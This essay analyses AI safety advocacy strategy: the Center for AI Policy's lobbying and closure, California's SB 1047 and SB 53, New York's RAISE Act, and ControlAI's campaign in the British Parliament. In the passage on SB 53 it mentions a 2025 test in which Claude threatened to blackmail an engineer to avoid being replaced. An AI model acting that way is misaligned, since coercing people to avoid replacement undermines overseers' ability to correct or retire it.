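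CAIP's own history partly supports this answer. Its founders had no political experience, and within two years its staff were editing bills for senior members of Congress. But by then CAIP had hired people with at least a decade of experience on Capitol Hill, including former aides to a Republican and a Democrat in the House. So it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from practice and how much from the skills and contacts the new hires already had.

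Green-Lowe answered the objection that there were too few senior advocates by saying that nobody had seriously tried to hire them. Experienced lobbyists have families and mortgages and are unlikely to leave a secure job for a group with six months of funding. He wanted donors to commit funding for several years, double or triple the budgets of existing groups, and pay for recruiters, who charge about 20 percent of a new employee's salary. This is the least convincing part of his case, since filling CAIP's ten posts had taken him most of 2024, and several people later told the former employee that CAIP's worst mistake had been to hire too quickly. More money might have allowed him to choose better, but it would also have increased the pressure to hire.

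### The calendar

Green-Lowe wanted to hurry mainly because laws take a long time to pass and put into practice. He thought Congress would need at least six to nine months to pass even a popular bill. A federal agency would then take several months to hire staff and several more to write the rules, and companies would get a few months to comply. A bill introduced with strong support in May 2025 might produce working rules by October 2027, 29 months later. But AI safety groups did not have strong support, and he guessed that building a mass movement would take three more years. The table applies his figures to that case and to the new Congress that meets in January 2027.

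| Starting point | Bill introduced | Congress passes it | Rules in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong support in May 2025 | May 2025 | November 2025 to February 2026 | October 2027 |
| Movement built from May 2025 | May 2028 | November 2028 to February 2029 | October 2030 |
| Strong support in January 2027 | January 2027 | July to October 2027 | June 2029 |

Even these dates are optimistic. Bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so one introduced in May 2028 would have less than eight months to pass before its supporters had to start again.

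Green-Lowe mentioned forecasts that superintelligence would arrive in 2027 or 2028. If it arrives in 2027, his fastest route would have been barely in time, and a mass movement would be years too late. By his calendar, the case for immediate lobbying is strongest if superintelligence arrives around 2030. People who accept the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median of 2050 might see no need to hurry. He answered that the government must set rules while it can still control the companies, and he thought controlling them would be much harder once the armed forces depended on their software.

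A crisis could shorten the process. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. But the Dodd-Frank Act, the main financial reform after the crash of September 2008, took almost two years to pass, and regulators then had to write the detailed rules.

### Lobbying now to be ready for a crisis

CAIP's strategy was only partly advocacy-first because, as Green-Lowe admitted to a reader, it was mainly preparing for a crisis. He wanted Congress to find CAIP's proposals "comfortable, serious, and well-understood", so that it could turn to them when something forced it to act. He thought the movement might already have wasted one opportunity in the spring of 2023, when warnings from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and from Sam Altman alarmed Congress. At the time, advocates had no bill to offer and no network to support one.

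Like Horizon's funders, CAIP was building up contacts, but it did so by lobbying for a bill. Offices that knew CAIP also knew what it wanted, and CAIP learned which parts of the bill they could accept. Lobbying used up little of its influence and probably added some, so r in the earlier calculation was high.

However, this plan works only if the organisation still exists when the crisis comes. If each year has a 10 percent chance of bringing one, as in the earlier example, a group that lasts two years has a 19 percent chance of existing when one happens, and a group that lasts ten years has a 65 percent chance. One would-be donor commented on Green-Lowe's appeal that relationships in Washington take years to become useful, so money for CAIP would achieve much more if CAIP survived. The donor did not want to give alone, so Green-Lowe suggested giving through Manifund, a website for funding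 projects, which would pass on the money only if donations totalled at least $50,000.

### Why the donors stopped giving

In 2024 several donors wrote cheques for $100,000 or more after a single half-hour call. For each new employee, Green-Lowe spent about 80 hours recruiting and one hour raising the money to pay them. In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and several other donors turned it down. According to Green-Lowe, none of them gave him a specific criticism. Some had better uses for the money or no longer thought politics was a good way to make AI safer, and some had heard from others that CAIP was not worth funding. He also said Manifund had refused, but someone from Manifund replied that they had not spoken with CAIP before and were willing to help.

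CAIP's legal form made these donors harder to replace. It was a 501(c)(4), so donations to it were not tax-deductible, and charities can give such groups only limited amounts. CAIP estimated that a charity could have done about 40 percent of its work, and it was setting one up, but a private donor's pledge to the new charity was held up while the tax authorities considered the application.

One reader of the appeal warned others to be careful about rescuing an organisation that every major funder had rejected. The reader argued that funders often know things they can't publish and critics usually want to stay anonymous, so donors who see only the appeal may not know why funders refused. The reader added that other advocacy groups were not in such trouble. Another reader, who had worked with CAIP, called its team highly competent and said it had kept the issue nonpartisan. A third gave $10,000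 after deciding that donating to CAIP was the best use of extra money he knew of.

The former employee at first thought that donors opposed advocacy in general, but put more of the blame on CAIP after talking to people who knew the funders. It had given some people jobs that did not suit them, it lacked technical expertise, and its staff disagreed about how to pursue its mission. Two founding members left early. One team member explained that they had become less hopeful about passing major legislation in the next few years, were not excited about the team, and did not think advocacy suited them. Nobody the former employee spoke to thought that CAIP had done more harm than good.

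Other lobbying groups survived, which suggests that donors were willing to fund some advocacy. Americans for Responsible Innovation had large grants from Open Philanthropy, and Encode had money from the Future of Life Institute. But Americans for Responsible Innovation also worked on AI's present harms and promoted more moderate bills, whereas CAIP told Congress about catastrophic risks and asked for binding rules on the biggest companies. Donors may have disliked both that approach and the way CAIP carried it out, and CAIP's closure doesn't show how much each mattered.

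The lack of a law is also weak evidence about whether CAIP should have waited, because most of the issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed were unchanged after four years, and CAIP lasted about two. Its closure is better evidence that a group can gain influence with Congress while losing it with donors, and that a group planning to wait for a crisis needs several years of funding from the start.

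### What became of the contacts and drafts

Green-Lowe had warned that closing would damage CAIP's relationships with Congress and make it harder for later advocates to get a hearing. At the time, CAIP was planning to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington that autumn. It was also waiting for answers on fifteen proposals that several offices had invited for the annual defence and spending bills. An office that invites a proposal and then has nobody to discuss it with may be slower to invite one from the next group.

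The size of the loss depends partly on where CAIP's staff went, because a lobbyist who moves to another AI group can take most of their contacts along. Wherever they went, a successor would have to earn the trust that offices had placed in CAIP, and many of the staffers in those offices will have changed jobs by the time one appears.

In its closing notice, the Center for AI Policy said that its network of young campaigners would continue and that Green-Lowe and volunteer experts would still review draft bills for free. It left its bill and research papers on its website and kept its legal status in case new money arrived. The former employee also compiled internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a similar group.

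The drafts are easier to preserve than the contacts, but they also lose value. CAIP's bill identified dangerous models partly by the computing power used to train them, and Green-Lowe had admitted that such thresholds could quickly go out of date. When CAIP closed, the former employee knew of no other advocacy group still working on a bill of that scope.

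## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

CAIP never got its audit requirement to a vote in Congress. A California bill with a similar requirement, SB 1047, passed both houses of the state legislature in August 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a weaker law by the same senator. Many of the same people worked on both bills in the same state, so the two bills are a fairly good test of whether an early defeat uses up a movement's influence or adds to it.

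### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Encode and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored it, along with Economic Security California Action, a progressive group with wider interests. The progressive group wanted CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and start-ups. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporter's account, there was a deal to put its wishes and the safety advocates' into one bill.

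The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied mainly to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. A developer of such a model would have had to:

- be able to shut the model down completely, and write a safety plan, before starting to train it,
- test before release whether the model could cause or materially help to cause a "critical harm",
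- withhold the model if the risk of such a harm was unreasonable,
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026,
- report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks that did $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. Companies running large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved yearly updates to the computing threshold.

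If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could have been fined up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model that just reached the $100 million threshold, the maximum fines would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

### Concessions, opponents and votes

Wiener called the bill "a light touch, commonsense measure" in his office's press release *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. He said it wrote into law what the largest companies had already promised to do, which CalMatters (2024) reported meant the safety tests they had agreed with President Biden and other leaders. A critic of the bill, writing in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, found this description absurd. The critic argued that the bill contained much besides the liability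 rules, the only part to receive much public debate, and gave the example of customer checks at data centres, which hardly came up. Nate Soares of MIRI had the opposite complaint, that the bill was too guarded.

Wiener made many concessions. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August alone. An earlier version, summarised in Plural Policy's *Scott Wiener*, would have created a regulator called the Frontier Model Division, with the power to charge fees. The final text had the board instead. *Guide to SB 1047* attributes some of the changes to Anthropic and considers many of them plain improvements.

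The concessions won over few opponents and lost the bill some goodwill. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies told legislators in *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix it. Eleveld and Jaisimha, the founders of the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that wants AI safeguards, thought it had become too weak. They wrote in *California SB 1047* (2024) that the technology lobby had turned a watchdog into a lapdog. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* granted that the new version would be among the lightest ways to deal with dangerous AI, if AI were that dangerous, but denied that it was.

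OpenAI came out against SB 1047 in the week before the Assembly vote, arguing that regulation belonged at the federal level. According to Fortune (2024), Nancy Pelosi, Representative Ro Khanna and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, also objected. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* reported that the start-up incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz collected protest letters signed by more than a hundred start-ups. Supporters included Elon Musk, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), Anthropic. Opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one in a legislative tally cited by Pluribus News.

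The legislature passed the bill anyway. The Senate first approved it in May by 32 votes to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). At the end of August, the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate approved the final version 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. Counts published at the time put the Assembly vote at 41 to 9 or 49 to 15.

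While Wiener was weakening the bill, the number of senators voting against it rose from one to nine. This could be counter-mobilisation, or most of the industry may not have been paying attention in May. A participant in a forum discussion, *Why didn't industry succeed in killing SB1047*, had expected the bill to die in one of its first three committees and listed late opposition as one possible reason it survived.

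### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and might have to act without Congress. He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected to applying strict standards to a large model even when people used it for basic tasks, and he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reported that he announced the same day that experts would help the state with the problem.

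Taken literally, these reasons call for a broader law. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* called this logic nonsensical because a broader law would have been even less likely to pass. The law Newsom signed a year later used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and placed most of its duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. So covering only the largest developers was not a decisive objection for him, at least by then.

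### Leicht's warning and Green-Lowe's reply

Soon after the veto, Leicht argued in *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto* that it would make safety laws harder to pass everywhere. Politicians abroad think of California as left-wing, fond of regulation and unusually well informed about AI. If even California refuses a safety bill, legislators elsewhere who know less about AI may conclude that the case for such laws is weak. Leicht thought supporters had made this worse by describing the bill as minimal. Foreign governments might also wonder how they would enforce their own rules on companies whose home state would not regulate them.

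Leicht was most worried about the bill's opponents. Before SB 1047, advocates could present AI safety as common sense, and politicians could support it without expecting much opposition. The campaign brought together companies, open-source developers and sceptical academics, who would be ready for the next bill. Leicht believed advocates had just had their easiest chance. Signing the bill would also have hardened the opposition, but advocates would have gained a law. He also expected computing thresholds to be harder to defend now that a governor had criticised them in a veto.

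Leicht did not at first conclude that the attempt had been a mistake, but by December he was closer to saying so. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, suggested that advocates should have used their first policy window to build up government AI safety institutes, which gain expertise and make few enemies. A rule against future dangers imposes costs immediately without visibly improving anyone's life. Some advocates had also relied heavily on the danger of AI-assisted pathogens, he wrote, and lost credibility when early evidence suggested that the current risk was limited. He thought it might be better to start the political fight once the harm was easier to see. In terms of the earlier calculation, he expected e to rise and thought r might be negative. He admitted that his argument would be weaker if AI became dangerous suddenly, without smaller accidents first.

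Institutes do not escape politics either, as the Trump administration's changes to the American one soon showed.

Green-Lowe called Leicht one of the clearest exponents of this view and accepted that the veto might make other lawmakers doubt the case. But he saw no good alternative to trying, because he thought advocates who waited would look dishonest. If they warned about AI for years without proposing a law, people would ask whether they meant it or were trying to distract attention from the harm AI was already doing. If they kept quiet until a better moment, people would ask why they had hidden what they knew.

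He also thought that delay only postpones opposition. Most of the 299 federal lobbyists he had counted at four companies would have had those jobs without any AI safety movement, because the companies also fight over copyright, electricity and privacy. A bill takes months to get through committees, while a public relations firm can organise a campaign against it in a couple of weeks. Opposition follows a bill whenever someone introduces it, so people can wrongly blame the opposition on introducing the bill too early.

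Green-Lowe's argument is convincing for the four companies, though he was counting lobbyists in Washington and SB 1047 was fought in Sacramento. It is less convincing for the start-ups that signed the protest letters. Few of them would have had a lobbyist, and the bill gave them a reason to join a campaign and meet the others in it. Green-Lowe showed that strong opponents already existed, whereas Leicht argued that new ones had joined them and that all were now better organised. If Leicht was right, the next bill should have met stronger opposition than SB 1047 did.

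### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom's experts became a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court judge. In its final report in June 2025, the group recommended that companies disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, and that whistleblowers get stronger protection. The report did not endorse any bill. Wiener used its recommendations for his next bill, SB 53, and his allies sent legislators a letter matching four of the recommendations to parts of the bill, which is reproduced in California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

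Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The table compares the version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed with the version of SB 53 that he signed.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Must show reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Company chooses its own standards, publishes them and must follow them |
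| Release of a model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| New state body | Board of Frontier Models | No regulator; the emergency services office receives reports |
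| AI companies | Anthropic for; OpenAI and Meta against | Anthropic for; OpenAI says it did not oppose the bill |

A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for any company that has to publish a safety plan. But the state can impose it on a company just for failing to publish or follow its plan, while SB 1047's percentage fines required harm or an imminent threat.

SB 53 was stronger earlier in 2025. To satisfy opponents, legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030, lowered the maximum fine, which had been $10 million, and removed whistleblower protections for contractors. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. California has now failed twice to enact outside audits, the one thing the ten-person group wants.

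Opposition to SB 53 was smaller than Leicht had feared. The Senate analysis lists 48 supporting organisations and 8 opponents, whereas opponents of SB 1047 had outnumbered supporters by more than three to one. The list counts a trade association representing hundreds of companies the same as a small nonprofit, and some groups may not have had time to respond to the last amendments. The Chamber of Commerce, which had called SB 1047 impossible to fix, opposed SB 53 "unless amended", as did two other trade associations. The Transparency Coalition supported SB 53, although it was weaker than the bill the coalition's founders had called a lapdog. Andreessen Horowitz still opposed it, according to Project Liberty.

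Leicht may still be right about the opponents. They had less to object to the second time, and they may have been strong enough to get audits removed before the final vote. But his worry about computing thresholds turned out to be mistaken, at least in California.

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 votes to 7, compared with 48 to 16 for SB 1047. The Senate had approved SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May, but that vote is weak evidence of support for the main disclosure duties, which the Assembly added in September. Legislators were about as willing to regulate AI in 2024 as in 2025, and the main difference was that Newsom signed the second bill.

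### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, less than nine months after Newsom's veto. Lawmakers there had evidently not taken the veto as proof that the case for such a law was weak. Their bill resembled SB 1047 in some ways. It forbade companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

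Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than California's usual 15 days. Alex Bores, the act's sponsor in the state Assembly, and Wiener both later ran for Congress. The laws they had written faced the threat of federal preemption.

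### Why the later laws passed

There is good evidence that the defeat of SB 1047 helped produce SB 53. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025) collects statements from Newsom, Wiener and the leaders of the working group, all of whom connected the new law with the report Newsom had requested after vetoing SB 1047. If SB 1047 had died in committee, he would have had no veto to follow up. The advocates also brought their experience of SB 1047 to SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills, and Nathan Calvin, who argued for SB 1047 at the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, had moved to Encode by the time it was working on SB 53.

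These statements are also convenient for the people who made them. Newsom could present his veto as the first step towards a better law, and Wiener had good reason to be polite to the governor who had just signed his bill. The sponsors of SB 1047 (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) had already claimed on the day of the veto that the bill had pushed AI safety to the front of a national movement (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024), but campaigners usually make claims like this after a defeat.

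The content of the laws suggests a simpler explanation, that the advocates settled for less. The legislatures of California and New York each passed a bill that could have kept a dangerous model off the market, but each state ended up with a law based on disclosure and fines that large companies can easily afford. After the veto, *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) advised supporters to tailor their next attempt. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out before the signing that SB 53 left out the most controversial part of SB 1047.

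If Newsom would have signed a disclosure law in 2024, pursuing SB 1047 set the movement back a year. But advocates may not have known what he would accept until he rejected a bill, and SB 53 probably looked more moderate because people remembered SB 1047. The explanation that advocates learned from the defeat overlaps with the explanation that they asked for less, since a movement can ask for less because of what it learned.

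Growing public concern is a less convincing explanation on its own, because polls already showed overwhelming support for regulating AI in 2024, by Transformer's account, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Other things changed between the two bills for reasons unrelated to SB 1047. Legislators considering SB 53 could read in the committee's analysis about a 2025 test in which Anthropic's Claude threatened to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. An attempt in Congress to ban state AI safety laws had also failed, and Project Liberty thought the attempt had united state lawmakers in defence of their right to regulate. Even opponents had expected some kind of law. When CalChamber welcomed the veto, it predicted that work on new standards would begin in 2025.

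Newsom seems to have signed SB 53 mostly because its requirements were weaker than SB 1047's, while the earlier veto explains why California had a bill ready by 2025 and why the bill took the form it did. SB 53 became law less than 20 months after Wiener introduced SB 1047, which is quick compared with most of the federal issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed. For the movement as a whole, r was therefore probably above zero, but it was lower for anyone whose main aim was audits or a power to stop a release.

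Better evidence may exist in records that are not public. Notes from Newsom's office in the summer of 2024 might show whether his staff had told Wiener which provisions he would sign. If they had offered to accept a disclosure law, SB 1047 would be much harder to defend as necessary preparation. Answers to the same poll question before and after the veto would show whether public concern had grown. Spending reports from lobbyists in Sacramento could help settle the argument between Leicht and Green-Lowe. A jump in spending after February 2024 that lasted into 2025 would support Leicht, while a steady rise that began before the bill would support Green-Lowe.

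The requirements in later bills on the most powerful models are a more useful measure than the number of AI laws, because most AI laws have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Newsom had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the month before he vetoed SB 1047, and AB 1651, which he signed in August 2026, concerns AI and the State Bar. If bills such as Illinois's SB 315 can restore outside audits or the power to block a release and still become law, then advocates did not have to give up as much as they did in 2025.

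## ControlAI's direct briefings of British lawmakers

ControlAI has been much blunter with British lawmakers than Senator Wiener was when he presented SB 1047 as a light-touch measure. Its staff tell members of Parliament that companies are racing to build superintelligence, by which they mean AI more intelligent than all of humanity combined, and that it could cause human extinction. They then ask each member to publicly support binding regulation. ControlAI had between 9 and 15 employees in 2025 and early 2026, about as many as CAIP, and roughly three of them worked on the British Parliament.

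### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* has two steps. The first is to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. The second is to inform everyone relevant in a democracy, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and convince them to take a position. Gabriel Alfour, who originated the plan, thinks most of these people have never heard of superintelligence or of what it would take to prevent it.

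ControlAI began sending cold emails to British lawmakers in December 2024, when it had no contacts in Parliament. It briefed those who agreed to meet, explicitly mentioning extinction and superintelligence. It then asked them to sign a statement, and later looked for something else each could do, such as asking for a debate or introducing a bill. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* offers MPs a finished draft.

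The statement is milder than the briefing. Its signatories note that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company chiefs have called extinction risk from AI a global priority, but they don't have to say themselves that AI could kill everyone. They declare that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. They also ask the Labour government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI, so Labour MPs who sign are supporting a commitment their own party made.

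Alfour divides the work into four steps: attention, information, persuasion and action. ControlAI gets the public's attention with advertisements and politicians' attention with cold emails. The evidence Alfour shares most often to inform them is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. He considers persuasion so easy that ControlAI more or less skips it, because lawmakers already want everyone, including themselves, to stay alive. Action is harder because most lawmakers can do very little alone, so ControlAI has to work out a different request for each one.

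One reader replied that persuasion looks easy only when the request is small. The reader argued that a politician may sign a vague statement after one briefing, but would have to accept the whole argument before voting for a law that stopped companies from making a lot of money. Alfour answered that he wants a series of public acts, each harder and more important than the last. If he is right about persuasion, ControlAI should keep most of its supporters as its requests get harder.

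### Counting the supporters

In February 2026 Alfour reported that ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 supported its campaign. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* put the number of supporters at 125 by 5 May. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. lgonza and a co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on their draft.

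Just under half of the lawmakers who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent more than 10,000 emails, which led to an estimated five to ten signatures. Each signature took at least 1,000 emails, compared with about two meetings.

lgonza compared the campaign with eight others and judged it among the fastest in recent British politics. The closest match was Zero Hour, a small group that asks parliamentarians to back a climate and nature bill. It had signed up 192 MPs and 54 peers in about five and a half years. ControlAI appears to have recruited at twice that speed, but the lead disappears if one counts only MPs, since each campaign gained about 35 a year. Matching Zero Hour was still an achievement for a group with a much less familiar cause. At the same rate, though, ControlAI would need another eight years to sign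 up a majority of the Commons.

Recruitment also seems to have slowed. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025) reported that the campaign had passed 100 parliamentarians by early December 2025. At the end of July 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the total at more than 125. Alfour had expected support to snowball, but ControlAI may have been putting its effort into harder requests instead, as he had said it would.

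Even signatures that are easy for MPs to give can matter if there are enough of them. Friends of the Earth persuaded 412 MPs, nearly two thirds of the Commons, to sign a motion for a climate law, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. But about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs during that campaign, and ControlAI doesn't have comparable public support.

### The Spectre

Alfour thinks these results show that much of the AI safety movement was wrong about politicians. Before the campaign, he writes, many experts told him that extinction, superintelligence and binding regulation were too far outside the Overton window. Some suggested talking instead about "downside risks" or current problems. He now thinks AI policy groups should stop worrying about the Overton window until they have told politicians about the danger.

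He calls the source of this caution "the Spectre", a tendency, built up over a decade, to find respectable things to do instead of warning people about extinction. A rich person who worries about AI can invest in Anthropic. An engineer can join an AI company's safety team or an organisation that tests models, and a policy specialist can join a think tank that hardly ever mentions extinction to officials. Philanthropists can fund any of these.

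Alfour grants that each choice is defensible on its own, but he thinks that because of the pattern, politicians and the public are hearing about extinction ten years late. He blames fear of seeming extreme, a taste for overly clever plans, and the self-interest of people with ties to AI companies. He says that when he was raising money for ControlAI, people repeatedly asked why he didn't run a less problematic project.

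The British campaign is evidence against the view that the subject was unmentionable, but it doesn't show that testing models or advising governments achieves less. One LessWrong reader found a speech on superintelligence by Ben Lake, a Welsh MP who had signed the statement. Much of the speech concerned experiments by Apollo, which tests AI models. Lake might have had less to say without the technical work that Alfour considers a diversion.

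Alfour also asked readers to examine their motives if their first thought was that the result applied only to Britain, or that signing a statement isn't regulation. He admitted both were fair questions. But if raising them is a sign of the Spectre's influence, critics can hardly dispute the theory without seeming to confirm it. Ngo's account of power-seeking had a similar weakness.

### What a signature is worth

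The reader who found Lake's speech was the campaign's most persistent critic. He counted 35 members of the Commons among the 112 supporters, about 5 percent of its 650 seats, and looked up five of them at random. He found that all but Lake had either said nothing about AI or talked about deepfakes, fake nude images of women made by the chatbot Grok, or the effect of data centres on the climate. He doubted that any MP considered an AI takeover one of their five most important issues.

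He also pointed out that 33 MPs had signed an unrelated early day motion on AI, dated 3 February. An early day motion is a formal statement that MPs can support simply by adding their names. If an ordinary motion could attract almost as many MPs as ControlAI had, the campaign might be finding members who already disliked AI.

Alfour replied that he had not been writing a report on ControlAI's impact, and that the reader had overlooked the briefings and two debates in the House of Lords. The reader apologised for forgetting the debates but was not impressed by them, because the Lords has little power and discusses five to ten issues every working day. Others disagreed with the reader. The director of CeSIA, which does similar work in France, thought 112 supporters was impressive.

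Five MPs is a very small sample, and an internet search will not find what an MP has told a minister in private. But other evidence suggests that supporters want different things. Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP, leads the campaign in the Lords. She told Ahmed that success for her would be "serious and significant investment" in British AI, together with formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat and guardrails against it. She worried about both extinction and Britain's dependence on American and Chinese models.

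Habryka had a different objection, to ControlAI's earlier campaign against deepfakes. He thought its page exaggerated the problem and relied on cherry-picked statistics, and he guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith, using deepfakes to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. He said that a page for the general public could not read like a LessWrong post, that the full arguments were in a separate report, and that Habryka had never sent him a case against them.

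Habryka offered no direct evidence about ControlAI's motives. If he was right, ControlAI campaigned on a milder worry than the one that motivated it, which Alfour now criticises others for doing. By Alfour's account, the group ran short campaigns on several subjects to get its funding started, then raised money for a long campaign on extinction. So even an organisation that puts advocacy first began by building up some resources on easier subjects.

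### Nate Soares and the American version

Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, had made a similar argument to Americans in the summer of 2025. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argued that people who work on AI policy should say what they believe "loudly and often". He thinks listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of a belief and treat it as shameful too. By courage he means naming the main danger plainly, which an advocate can do politely, for example by telling a senator that he doesn't have to agree and offering to work with him on other things in the meantime. Someone who fears superintelligence but talks only about terrorists making biological weapons is not showing courage in this sense.

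He described a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries, and feared that AI would start improving itself and wipe out humanity, perhaps beginning within three years.

Soares also cited reactions to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals before publication. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. These are good results for a book with such a stark title, but Soares acknowledged that the evidence was partly filtered. Most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book privately would not yet do so in public. Their reluctance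 matters more to someone trying to pass a law than praise from security professionals.

Soares had advised the drafters of SB 1047 to be much more explicit about extinction and to demand stronger rules. One of them, a friend of his, thought the veto proved him wrong, since a slightly less controversial bill might have become law. Soares drew the opposite conclusion. He noted that Ted Cruz had warned that regulation would put America behind China, and that JD Vance had said it would entrench the biggest companies. Soares took this to mean that they saw AI safety bills as ordinary regulation of a growing industry. He thought people would find it "fishy" if someone who expected everyone to die asked only for annual reports.

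The bill went beyond requiring reports, since it could have blocked a model's release. Soares also accepted that the veto fit both his view and his friend's. The friend later said that the endorsements had slightly upset their model of the Overton window, but added that the success of blunt language in 2025 did not mean it would have worked in 2023. This is also a serious problem for Alfour's charge, because experts who advised caution before 2024 may have been right about that period and then failed to notice that politicians had changed.

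Some of Soares's readers agreed with him about tone but not about the size of the risk. One suggested that people find a position they can state without embarrassment, even if it is only that the danger is real and deserves more attention. Another warned that if a speaker treats a claim as obvious when the listener has never considered it, the listener may feel unable to ask questions. A lobbyist can follow both suggestions and still mention the risk of extinction in the first meeting.

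### From a statement to a ban

ControlAI's supporters have since spoken in Parliament as well as signing. Parallel Parliament's copy of the official record, *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), includes Lord Fairfax's plea to protect humanity from the risks of superintelligence, "including extinction". He feared there might be only five years to do it. Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a debate on an international moratorium by thanking ControlAI for its support, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

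The debates do not seem to have changed the government's position at first. A minister had already written in December 2025 that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Asked about AI legislation in July 2026, a minister pointed instead to a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

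Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has gone furthest along Alfour's series of progressively harder acts. In March 2026, after joining the campaign, he worked with ControlAI to propose an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored the amendment, which would have let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported that the government later rejected the idea of such a "kill switch".

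On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* describes its main provisions. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security by disabling or evading the human authorities responsible for it. People who broke the ban could face large fines or prison. The government would have to monitor and restrict the technologies leading to superintelligence and seek a worldwide ban.

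Any backbencher can try to introduce a bill this way, but such bills very rarely become law without government support. The government immediately said a ban was not the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower measures, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

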